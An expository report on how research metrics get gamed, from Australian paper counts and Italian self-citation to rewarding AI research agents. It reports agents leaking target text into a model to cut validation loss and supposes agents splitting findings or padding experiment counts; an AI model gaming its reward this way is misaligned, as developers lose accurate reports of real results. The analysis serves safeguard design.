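# What research metrics teach about rewarding AI researchers by results

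## How people and AI agents are rewarded for measured research results

Governments, universities and funders have long given researchers money, posts and prestige based on how many papers they publish, how often other papers cite them, or how experts grade them. AI developers now reward AI research agents in a similar way. These agents are programs, built on large language models, that propose ideas, write the code to test them and run the experiments. An agent is an outcome-rewarded AI researcher when its developers train it on the measured results or use those results to select among its attempts.

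Rewarding people or AI agents for research results requires someone to score work that they cannot fully inspect. The evaluator wants findings that are true and useful, but cannot tell from a finished paper alone whether its findings are either. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, says the fundamental problem of research evaluation is that quality is unobservable. So the evaluator picks a number that usually goes along with quality. The number is the measure, and what the evaluator wants it to stand for is the target. Researchers then adapt to the measure. Some of the adaptation serves the target, as when a department drops its weakest projects. The rest is gaming, which means raising the measure by actions that do not serve the target, whether or not they break a rule. Traag cites studies in which researchers already had a journal's impact factor (roughly, the average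 citations to its recent papers) in mind when deciding what to work on.

How far effort drifts towards the measure depends on how much checking the payer can afford. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put this into a small model. A paper has a true value T. Reviewers check a share q of claims properly and judge the rest by appearances, which adds an error Δ, so the score is S = T + (1 − q)Δ. Suppose reviewers can check a quarter of the claims, and the errors vary as much between papers as true value does. The correlation between score and truth is then 0.80. (The formula blends checked and unchecked judgement for every paper. If reviewers checked one paper in four and skimmed the others, it would be about 0.76.)

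You and colleagues then let the researchers in their model divide their effort between being right and looking good. Effort on being right falls as checking gets scarcer. It reaches zero once the return on looking good, (1 − q)γ, is at least as large as the return on the first bit of honest work. Here γ is the return on looking good when nobody checks. Neither return depends on a journal's past reputation, so a respected journal can reach this point while its record still looks fine. Tools that produce plausible papers with little effort bring journals closer to this point, since they add claims to check and make it easier to look good.

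### How output becomes money or a post

Performance-based funding is a national system that divides research money among institutions by their assessed past output. In its most mechanical version, a ministry sets aside a sum and assigns points to each type of publication, such as a journal article or a book. Universities report their publications, officials add up the points, and a university with 5% of the points gets 5% of the money. The scoring rules matter, and they have varied by country. According to Traag, Norway paid more for publications in a higher tier of outlets and split the credit for joint papers, whereas Australia's earlier formula did not grade publications by impact.

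A citation threshold is a minimum that a ministry or university sets for individual researchers. Candidates below it cannot be promoted, as under Italy's thresholds for professorships. The minimum may be a total number of citations or an h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If the minimum is 200 citations, the 200th may decide a researcher's career, but the next fifty bring no further reward. Citations that authors make to their own earlier work count as much as any others unless the rule excludes them.

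In a national research assessment, such as the UK's Research Excellence Framework, universities periodically submit work for expert panels in each field to grade. The government uses the grades to set funding until the next round. Traag notes that many such systems also contribute to competition for prestige.

### Two ways to reward an AI researcher

An AI agent might have one simple job, which is to lower the validation loss of a small language model. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and validation loss measures how badly it predicts text kept out of its training. The agent edits the code that trains the model, and a short training run then produces a new validation loss.

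One way to reward the agent is to search against a score, keeping the best attempts and discarding the rest. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a bare version of this, in which the agent keeps an edit only if the score improves. A report that an agent posted on Karpathy's behalf shows the error falling overnight from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or about 3%. More ambitious agents, such as those that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built at Anthropic for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, work on open research problems. Search improves the code but doesn't change the agent. AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* also distinguishes improving a separate small model from changing the researcher.

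*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. Training adjusts the model that does the research so that behaviour which earned more reward becomes more likely, and the change lasts beyond the task at hand.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried both on the running case, using a model with 124 million parameters and 25 minutes of training per idea. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, or zero if the code failed. In the search, an agent proposed 80 ideas in each of ten rounds, and its instructions included earlier ideas and their results. The best idea cut the loss from 3.255 to 3.141. With it, the model reached a fixed loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the original code, but the best human recipe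 took 2.1 minutes.

For reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues trained a different agent on batches of 128 ideas. Its average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, while the best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple edits, up from 51 at the start. The unedited code would have earned about 0.307, so the average idea was still worse than changing nothing. Because a failed run earned zero, an agent could raise its average just by proposing ideas that ran. Consistent with this, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the agent's reasoning got shorter during training. Search rewarded the best attempt, which is usually the one that matters in research, while reinforcement learning rewarded the typical one. The comparison between their results is imperfect because search used stronger models.

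### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists had already seen the underlying problem in monetary policy. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper by Charles Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, in the volumes of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. This led to Goodhart's law, which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited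 observation.

The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which was about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin. In the quotation, "target" means the number people aim at, whereas elsewhere in this report it means the thing the number stands for.

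Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes, and did so before Goodhart, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the measure. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer measured learning and the teaching got worse.

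### Four mechanisms

A Goodhart effect occurs when rewarding a measure weakens its link to the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Choosing the highest score can overstate a result even when nobody behaves badly. If the measure is the target plus random error, M = G + error, then whoever picks the highest M also tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose half the variation in an agent's scores reflects real differences between ideas and half is luck in the random numbers that start each run. With bell-shaped distributions, an idea that scores 0.02 better than average is then, on average, only 0.01 better. Repeated tries increase this selection bias. Among 100 equally good ideas, luck alone puts the top score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness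 in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores of AI agents vary by 2.2 to 6.0%, so many reported gains of 2 or 3% could be noise. Prime Intellect, which has set agents to train a small model in the fewest steps, accepts a record only if it meets a threshold for statistical significance. The threshold is meant to rule out luck with the random seed, as Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research*.

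El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm done by a measure's error depends decisively on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. A long tail makes the strong form more likely. For example, a bug that reports a near-perfect score once in a thousand runs is an error with a long tail, and an agent that makes thousands of runs will find it.

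Selecting for extreme values of a measure leads outside the range in which the measure tracked its target. A long list of papers was useful evidence for a hiring committee when each paper had only a few authors. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed over 120 million papers and found that researchers who started in the 1950s had a few coauthors on average over 25 years, against more than 60 for those who started in the 1990s. They also cite a physics paper on gravitational waves with over 1,000 authors. Even if none of them gamed the metric, listing that paper on a CV doesn't mean the same as listing one with a few authors. Si and colleagues similarly worry that their agents' best ideas may not work on larger models.

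A feature can accompany quality without causing it, so increasing the feature may not improve the work. Fire and Guestrin found that papers with longer reference lists get more citations, plausibly because thorough work tends to have both. Padding the list doesn't make the work more thorough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

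The adversarial response involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them, though the story may not be true. In research, authors cut one study into the smallest pieces that journals will publish. Reward hacking is the AI version, in which a system scores highly without doing what its developers intended. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside because the models involved were too weak for it, but models are no longer too weak. While Si and colleagues were building their system, agents several times changed the small model so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without teaching the model anything useful. Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings and made the final test reveal one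 token at a time. Developers have to guard against such leaks whether or not the agent intended them, because the effect on the score is the same.

### Which safeguards carry over

Universities and journals have built up safeguards against gaming research metrics, and these work for different reasons. The threat of a misconduct inquiry makes researchers fear for their careers. Disapproval threatens their reputations, but it is not a reliable deterrent. In surveys that Fire and Guestrin cite, with over 12,000 responses, most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics and many still felt pressure to take part. Cutting one study into five papers means writing five papers, and the extra work discourages it. Limited time caps the number of analyses a person can try before a deadline. A held-out test uses data or tasks that the researcher could not optimise against, so it depends on statistics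 rather than on anyone's motives.

The question for any safeguard, then, is what it relied on in people and whether an agent has it. A safeguard may rely on more than one thing. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before anyone knows the results, so the author gains nothing by chasing a striking result. But this also assumes that the author has not already run the study, which would cost most laboratories too much. If an agent can run the experiment in 25 minutes, a developer would have to check separately that it had not done so beforehand.

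Agents differ from people in three ways that bear on the answers. First, they make far more attempts. The search by Si and colleagues allowed for 800 ideas in ten rounds, and their reinforcement learning could test 128 ideas at once on 1,024 processors. Second, developers can log what an agent does and run it again. Si and colleagues' system stored the idea, the code change and the execution log for each completed run, a record that few human laboratories could match. Third, developers can retrain an agent, which changes how every later copy behaves, while a university can only hire, promote or dismiss researchers.

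## Rewarding the number of papers

Counting papers is an easy way to reward research, because officials only have to check that each paper exists and meets a minimum standard. Australia began paying universities this way in the 1990s, and researchers still disagree about how this affected Australian science.

### The Australian formula

The Australian government gave each university an operating grant, with roughly 5% earmarked for research. From the early 1990s it divided the research money by formula, at first according to how much outside funding each university had won. Butler (2004) explains in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* that universities began reporting their publications in 1993 and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995. The University of Queensland (1998) also says that in 1995 the government began using a wider index of performance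 to divide the main fund, the "research quantum". Some accounts, including *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016), date the policy to 1993 instead. The government used publications from 1993 and 1994 to set the payments for 1996, so a paper published in 1993 could earn its university money, although the government was not yet paying for publications that year.

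Universities could report eight kinds of publication for 1993 and 22 for 1994. After auditing a sample, the government cut the list to books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. In later rounds, a book counted as five units and everything else as one. Quality made no difference, so an article in *Nature* earned as much as one in a rarely cited journal.

In 1996, publications determined only 12.5% of the research quantum, while outside research income determined 82.5%. Butler calculated the value of a publication by taking all the money that depended on publication counts, including some for postgraduate awards, and dividing it by the number of units.

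| Funding year | 1996 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one unit (A$) | 761 | 1,089 | 3,307 |
| Money tied to publications (A$ million) | 32.1 | 26.6 | 88.9 |
| Units | 42,259 | 24,390 | 26,877 |

The value of a paper rose between 1996 and 2000 because the shorter list meant the money was divided among fewer units. It then tripled because the government began using formulas to distribute much more of its research funding. Butler's data on publishing end in 2000, so they show how academics behaved when a paper was worth around A$1,000 to their university. Butler (2003) reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

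### Why splitting a study pays

Suppose a ministry divides A$100,000 among ten universities in proportion to their papers, and each university publishes ten. Every paper earns A$1,000, and every university gets A$10,000. One university then splits each of its ten studies into two papers. It now has 20 of the 110 papers and gets A$18,182, while the others get A$9,091 each, although nobody has done any more research.

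If all ten universities split their studies, there are 200 papers worth A$500 each, and every university is back to A$10,000. The universities earn nothing extra for the 100 additional papers, which journals have had to review. But if one university went back to ten papers while the others each published 20, its payment would fall to A$5,263, so none can afford to stop on its own. The ministry would see national output double, even though the universities had done no more studies.

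### Butler's evidence

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Linda Butler of the Australian National University reported that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index had risen by 25% in a decade. The index, a database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), records the papers in selected journals and the citations between them. Australia's share rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% during the 1990s, according to Lab Online's *Australia's scientific research study* (2001). Butler also found that Australia's citation impact (roughly, how often other papers cite its papers) had declined relative to other countries over the same decade. Australia fell from sixth of 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening.

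Butler considered whether the method of counting or other changes in the universities could explain these trends, and compared two universities that had managed research differently since the late 1980s. She concluded that the main cause appeared to be a growing culture of evaluation, in which governments and universities awarded money for publication counts with little regard for quality.

To find out where the extra papers had gone, Butler sorted journals into quartiles by the average number of citations to their papers, repeating the sort for each five-year period. During the 1980s, Australian universities' share of the world's papers had barely changed in any quartile except the third, where it rose. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, their share rose by 28% in the most-cited quartile, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the bottom one.

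A university that started with 25 papers in each quartile and grew at these rates would end with about 32, 29, 39 and 50. Its papers in the best journals would increase in number but fall from 25% to 21% of its output. Some people took Butler's results as good news because of the increase in number. Butler replied that the government had meant to reward quality but was paying for quantity.

Several checks supported Butler's explanation. The number of university staff had grown no faster than before. Reforms in 1988 had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. The pattern also appeared at old universities such as Melbourne, whose share rose by 28% in the top quartile and 104% in the bottom one. Hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national science organisation, received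 no money under the formula, and Butler found no turning point in their output around 1989–93.

### The reanalysis

In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected its main conclusion. They found that Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research both improved after the country introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding a decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

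The *Journal of Informetrics* published this paper with a reply from Butler and several commentaries. Butler and Diana Hicks pointed out that universities can anticipate an incentive, which makes it hard to say when its effects should begin. Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider wrote that a policy can be called the cause of a change only if the policy came first, the two vary together, and nothing else explains the link. Aagaard, Schneider, Hicks and Jochen Gläser all thought the evidence could not settle the question either way. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two opposing conclusions and asked what could explain them.

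Timing is part of the answer, because Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before the government added publications to the formula. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, which summarises an earlier report by Butler, says that citations grew in line with papers during the 1990s but did not regain the ground lost in the second half of the 1980s. Anticipation of the new formula cannot explain a decline that early. A broader culture of evaluation might, but then the fall in rank is not evidence about paying for papers. The growth in the number of papers fits the dates much better, although the use of five-year periods makes it hard to tell exactly when that growth began.

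The choice of comparison matters too. A country's rank can fall while its citations rise, if other countries improve faster. Hospitals and government agencies are a better comparison because they worked in the same country and published in the same journals, but they faced other pressures. CSIRO, for instance, was increasingly looking for outside money. Butler also cited Spain, where output grew quickly after the government started in 1989 to pay bonuses for articles in prestigious journals. But in 2011, Osuna and colleagues compared researchers in the scheme with a control group and rejected the claim that the bonuses had caused the growth.

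Gu and Blackmore studied science at three Australian universities and found that publication rates rose without a decline in the status of the journals, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Ranking on research output*. This is some direct evidence against a fall in quality within Australian universities, but three universities are too few to overturn a national pattern.

Database coverage could have exaggerated the growth in output. A university had to prove that a journal was peer reviewed before claiming an article in it, but the government accepted any journal in the ISI indexes without this proof. Academics therefore had a reason to move papers into indexed journals, which would raise Butler's counts even if they did no more research. Many publications in some fields were outside the indexes. Butler and Visser later found that the indexes covered 90% of Australian universities' publications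 in chemistry but only 40% in engineering and 21% in computing.

Coverage can also create an apparent decline. *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"* (Leydesdorff, 2017) argues that this happened with British science in the 1980s. Analysts had used a fixed set of journals, which missed new areas of research. They had also divided the credit for joint papers, so growing international collaboration counted against Britain. Butler avoided part of this problem by re-sorting the journals in each period.

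Citations also take years to accumulate. Butler counted only those from the same five-year period as the paper, so a paper from 2000 had at most a year to collect any. This limit applied to every country, not just Australia, but it hid any later recovery. Van den Besselaar and colleagues used a longer series, which helps with this but also includes more years in which something other than the formula could have improved Australian research.

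Butler's evidence on volume is stronger than her evidence on impact. After universities began reporting their output, they published much more in indexed journals, and the growth was fastest in the least-cited ones. Other Australian research organisations showed no similar change in trend, so the payments probably contributed. But most of the fall in Australia's citation ranking came too early for the payments to have caused it, and the later improvement doesn't show that counting papers made research better.

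In 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping publications from the funding formula because counting them had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The universities' representative body objected. More than half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, were earning over 10% of their research quantum from publications, and one was earning over 40%. The government kept publications in the formula. Central Queensland University later said that collecting and checking its publication records cost more than the records brought in.

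### Norway's two levels

Norway wanted its universities to publish more but not to repeat Australia's experience. Its publication indicator, which the government first used to distribute money in 2006, sorts journals and book publishers into two levels. Level 1 includes any outlet that meets basic scholarly standards. Level 2 is for the leading outlets in each field and may cover at most about a fifth of the field's publications. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) explains that a journal article earns one point at level 1 and three at level 2, divided equally among its authors. With four authors, each share of a level 1 article is worth 0.25 points.

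The total paid out for points is still fixed, so each point is worth less as universities earn more of them, according to Schneider's *Publications or Citations* (2015). That total is around 2% of the sector's funding.

A lone author might choose between an easy journal, with an 80% chance of acceptance, and a selective one, with a 30% chance. Under Australia's formula, the expected reward is 0.8 units for the easy journal and 0.3 for the selective one. Under Norway's, it is 0.8 points and 0.9 points, so the selective journal is the better first choice. An author who tries it first and falls back on the easy one can expect about 1.5 points, though with some delay.

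The weights work less well when a better paper takes much more effort. If an author can write either one level 2 article or four level 1 articles in a year, the level 1 articles earn four points and the level 2 article earns three. Authors can also earn more points by splitting their work into several articles at the same level, since two articles earn twice as much as one.

Dividing points among authors removes the temptation to add colleagues' names to a paper, because a university gains nothing by adding its own staff. Italy's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 didn't divide credit, and it penalised universities when their professors had too few outputs to submit. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018) looked at professors who had published nothing in those years and then started to publish. At some universities,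 an unusually high share of these professors' papers had coauthors only from the same university. Colleagues may have added these professors' names as a favour, but genuine collaboration would produce the same pattern.

However, the rule favours fields in which people write alone. The average humanities professor in Norway earned about two and a half times as many points as the average professor of medicine, and Aagaard and colleagues thought that dividing credit was the main reason. Denmark copied the indicator but gave each broad area of research its own budget, so that historians and cancer researchers would not compete for the same money.

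Norwegian universities earned 82% more points in 2012 than in 2004. The number of their papers in Web of Science, the successor to the ISI indexes, rose by 69%. But that growth had begun before the indicator was introduced, and research funding also rose sharply. Aagaard and colleagues judged that the extra funding could explain only part of the increase, and that the indicator had probably contributed.

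Much of the growth came from people who had not been publishing before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff grew by about 21% from 2005 to 2012. Among those who published, the average number of articles rose by 20% at level 1 and 10% at level 2. Average points per publishing researcher fell by 9%, probably because papers had more authors. The growth stayed steady even as the payment per point fell, which is hard to explain if researchers were responding mainly to the money. Many institutions used the points to set targets for individuals, against the designers' advice.

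The evaluation found neither a decline nor an improvement in research quality. Citation impact stayed flat, and there was no sign that researchers were splitting their studies into smaller papers. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, who had all worked on the evaluation, later compared Norway directly with Australia. They found no sign that Norwegian researchers had deliberately moved their articles to the lowest-impact journals, and concluded that the two countries' experiences had differed.

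Van den Besselaar and Sandström objected in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the article's own evidence contradicted the claim that Norway's model performed better. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch said in their *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017) that they had not meant to make a causal claim. Without a causal claim, the comparison offers little support for Norway's weights. Norway started a decade later and was spending more on research, while money was tight in Australian universities. And if the formula did not reduce Australia's impact, the weights may have had no such harm to prevent. Norway's record does show that a country can pay for publications and see output rise quickly without a visible fall in citation impact.

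### Counting an AI agent's output

A developer could reward an AI researcher for the number of papers accepted, experiments completed or methods submitted. Each of these invites the response that Butler described, because an agent can raise the count without learning anything new. It can report one finding in two papers and send both to a lenient venue. It can test 12 settings of the same program and count them as 12 experiments instead of one. It can also change a minor detail of a method and submit it as another method.

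People can do these things too, but writing each extra paper takes them time. The number of indexed papers from Australian universities rose by 59%, from 37,721 in 1988–92 to 60,014 in 1996–2000. An agent could increase its output by that much overnight. The agent that Si and colleagues trained settled on two simple edits that ran reliably, even though it wasn't rewarded for quantity.

Norway's weights would need adjusting for the same reason. A ratio of three to one favours difficult work only if it takes less than three times as much computing as easy work. If an easy experiment takes one hour of computing and a demanding one takes ten, the agent earns more than three times as much reward per hour from easy experiments. Raising the ratio to ten to one would remove that advantage, but the agent could then earn more by making an experiment look demanding.

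It is safer to set the unit of credit before the agent starts. The developer can give credit once for answering a stated question, however many papers or experiments the agent produces. Norway's rule on sharing credit is also useful here, because if 50 copies of an agent work on a problem and each gets full credit for the same result, the developer has rewarded one finding 50 times.

A fixed pot does not solve the problem for agents any more than it did for universities. Some reinforcement learning methods score each attempt against the average of its batch, so attempts compete in a similar way. An attempt that splits its findings into more papers scores above the average, which makes splitting more likely. Once every attempt does it, none gains an advantage, but the agent has already learned to split its findings.

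Abramo and colleagues suggest paying for the total impact of the work instead, so that low-value papers would earn nothing. This removes the reward for volume itself, provided the funder can measure impact in a way researchers cannot easily inflate.

### What an auditor needs to know

Arnold (2017) notes in *PRFS Design*, a report for the European Commission, that there is little good evidence on the effects of national funding systems. Sīle and Vanderstraeten (2019), in *Measuring changes in publication patterns*, say that claims of a causal link between such systems and publication patterns appear unjustified. An auditor faces the same difficulty in telling whether a developer's new measure caused a change in an agent's output.

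The auditor should first establish when each change happened. In Australia, reporting began two years before publications entered the formula, so universities could have reacted to either. For an agent, the relevant dates are when the new reward was first used in training and when the agent's instructions first mentioned it. The auditor also needs results from well before the change. Without the earlier years, all of Norway's growth in indexed papers would have looked like an effect of the indicator.

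A comparison group helps separate the effect of a funding policy from changes that would have happened anyway. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, studied 31 countries from 1996 to 2016 and compared those with performance-based funding to those without it. Suppose output rises from 100 papers to 150 in the countries that adopt such funding, and from 100 to 130 in the others. The estimated effect is 20 papers, not 50. This estimate assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the funding, which is hard to check when governments choose their own policies.

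A response is easier to attribute to a rule when both are unusual. The Czech evaluation system gave credit for books that met certain minimum criteria. Broz and Stöckelová found a strong increase in such books, with universities and departments publishing their own academics. More research funding might explain a general increase in books, but not why so many met the criteria and were published by the authors' employers.

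AI developers can test a new reward in a way no ministry could, by starting with identical copies of a model, training some with the old reward and some with the new one, and giving all of them the same tasks and computing budget. They need several copies for each reward, because training runs differ by chance. The auditor should merge duplicates and findings that were split into several before counting them, and check how many still hold when somebody else reruns the work. Both the total number of sound findings and their share of the output are worth reporting, since a new reward can raise one while lowering the other.

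## Rewarding citations

Citations are the most common measure of a paper's impact, but they come from reference lists that researchers write themselves. Researchers can cite their own earlier work or agree with friends to cite each other's.

### How three citations change an h-index

Suppose a researcher has written five papers, with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations. Four papers have at least four citations, but only three have at least five, so the h-index is 4. The researcher then writes two new papers. Both cite the fifth paper, and one also cites the fourth. These three self-citations give all five original papers at least five citations, which raises the h-index to 5.

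The researcher's total citations have risen by 10%, from 30 to 33, while the h-index has risen by 25%. The same three citations would have left the h-index unchanged if they had all gone to the most-cited paper. Researchers who want a higher h-index therefore have a reason to cite whichever of their own papers are just short of the citations needed to raise it, even if other papers are more relevant.

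### Italy's promotion thresholds

Since 2012, anyone seeking to become an associate or full professor at an Italian university has first needed a national qualification, the National Scientific Habilitation. The government created it under a 2010 law, after complaints of nepotism and cronyism in hiring. The qualification doesn't guarantee a job, but the first two rounds drew more than 50,000 candidates, as Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues (2019) report in *The practice of self-citations*.

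Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, describe the rules at the time. In the sciences and engineering, the national evaluation agency, ANVUR, looked at a candidate's h-index and number of journal articles and citations. Candidates had to beat a threshold on two of the three. At first, each threshold was the median for people already in the post, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of Italy's full professors. A committee of five then made the final decision on those who passed. In the humanities and most social sciences, ANVUR counted publications and ignored citations.

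Since two of the three indicators depended on citations, every candidate in the sciences had to pass at least one citation threshold. Both citation indicators counted self-citations. ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round, so if the people who passed had inflated their citations, later candidates could face higher thresholds and more pressure to inflate their own.

### Italian papers citing Italian papers

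Baccini and colleagues wanted to detect self-citation and also "citation clubs", whose members cite each other to raise their scores. Clubs are hard to find because their members may never have written a paper together. But if most members work in the same country, their citations stay within it. Baccini and colleagues therefore defined a country's inwardness as

I = (S / C) × 100,

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers and S is the number that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. A country whose papers receive 1,000 citations, 224 of them from its own researchers, has an inwardness of 22.4%.

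That was Italy's figure in 2008, up from 20.6% in 2000. By 2016 it had reached 30.7%, second only to the United States among the 11 countries in the study. The other nine were Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

| Rise in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
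| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.2 | 3.6 |

If Italy had followed the average of the other ten countries after 2008, it would have reached about 26%. That leaves 4.7 percentage points to explain. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields, including engineering and mathematics.

### Other explanations for the rise

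International collaboration can raise inwardness without any gaming. If a French and an Italian researcher write a paper together, a later citation from either country counts as internal for both. But Baccini and colleagues found no unusual growth in Italy's international collaboration, which was the lowest of the European countries they studied.

Singh Chawla (2019) reports in *Researchers in Italy are increasingly citing researchers in Italy* that ANVUR's president and director pointed out that inwardness had started rising before 2010. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the inwardness figure for 2009 includes citations that papers published in 2009 received years later. A professor who began citing their own recent work in 2012 would therefore raise the figures for 2009 and 2010.

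John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford, said that the increase could be due to chance or, if real, to a minority of researchers. Chance is unlikely, because Italy's rise after 2008 was almost six standard deviations above the average of the other ten countries. An error in the original database is also unlikely, because Ludo Waltman of Leiden University told Singh Chawla that he got essentially the same results from about a million papers in Web of Science.

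D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, looked for unusually high self-citation in a list of about 100,000 of the world's most-cited scientists. Most of the 2,303 Italians on the list cited themselves about as much as their French, German and Japanese counterparts. However, 48 (2.1%) cited themselves at least as often as everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% of scientists in the five other countries examined. The list is also a poor place to look for inflated citations, because scientists cited this often had little need to inflate them. In *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations*, Ciavarella and D'Antuono (2019) accept that young researchers hoping to qualify may have caused some of the increase.

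They also argue that Italian research really improved. Italy had 2,065 scientists on a version of the list covering 1996 to 2017, and 12% more on the version for 2017 alone. The two periods overlap, so they don't cleanly compare Italy before and after the reform. More importantly, better research should attract citations from abroad too, so improvement by itself would not explain why the domestic share grew. Researchers could have become more careful about citing relevant Italian work, as a physicist suggested to Singh Chawla. Or they could have moved into narrower topics that mostly interested other Italians, although that would have had to happen in many fields at about the same time.

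### Which professors cited themselves more

National totals can't show whether the people with the most to gain changed their behaviour. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2018), in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four disciplines from 2002 to 2014. Three of the disciplines used citation thresholds, and self-citation rose in all three. In managerial engineering, it rose by 179% among assistant professors, 91% among associate professors and 43% among full professors, who had no further promotion to seek. The assistant professors started at about 0.5 self-citations per article and added 0.85. Researchers with fewer citations increased their self-citations more. Self-citation did not rise significantly in applied economics, where citations did not count.

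Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) found a smaller effect in a larger study, *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. They analysed over 15,000 Italian professors and allowed for other influences, such as how many earlier papers each professor could cite. Self-citations per paper rose by 9.5% on average after the reform. The rise appeared in every discipline and rank and varied with how much a professor stood to gain, and very few cases were extreme. Abramo and colleagues caution that some professors may just have started giving their own work due credit.

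Peroni and colleagues examined 35,673 articles by people who took part in the 2012 round and found that self-citation increased in 21 of 24 disciplines. The largest increase was in the arts and humanities, from 1.7 to 4.3 self-citations per article. This fits the incentive less well, because the habilitation did not use citations in those fields. They suggest that the rules for other fields influenced these authors too. They also had few recent articles in the arts and humanities, so that figure is uncertain.

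Self-citation alone probably can't explain the rise in Italy's inwardness. Abramo and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian papers in which self-citations made up 11% or 21% of all citations, depending on the definition. If Italy was similar, a 9.5% increase in self-citations would raise inwardness by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, well short of the actual 4.7. This rough calculation suggests that much of the rise came from citation clubs or something nobody has identified. There is little direct evidence for clubs, since Baccini and colleagues inferred them by ruling out alternatives.

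Together, the studies make it likely that many Italian researchers responded to the thresholds, mostly in small ways. Requiring candidates to pass two of the three thresholds did not prevent this, and neither did having a committee make the final decision.

### Buying and trading citations

Researchers can also pay for citations. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) started from a few suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a paper-sharing site for academics, and analysed just under 3,000 papers connected to them. About 1,000 seemed to exist to boost other people's citation counts, and the rest seemed to support the accounts of the likely sellers. Groups of papers shared most of their references, and some researchers got a large part of their ResearchGate citations from such groups. The evidence comes from these patterns, not from records of sales.

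Language models make selling citations cheaper, because the seller no longer needs people to write the papers. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes AI-generated papers on ResearchGate that cited one researcher far more than others. The investigators also uploaded their own papers in a controlled test and found weaknesses in the site's moderation.

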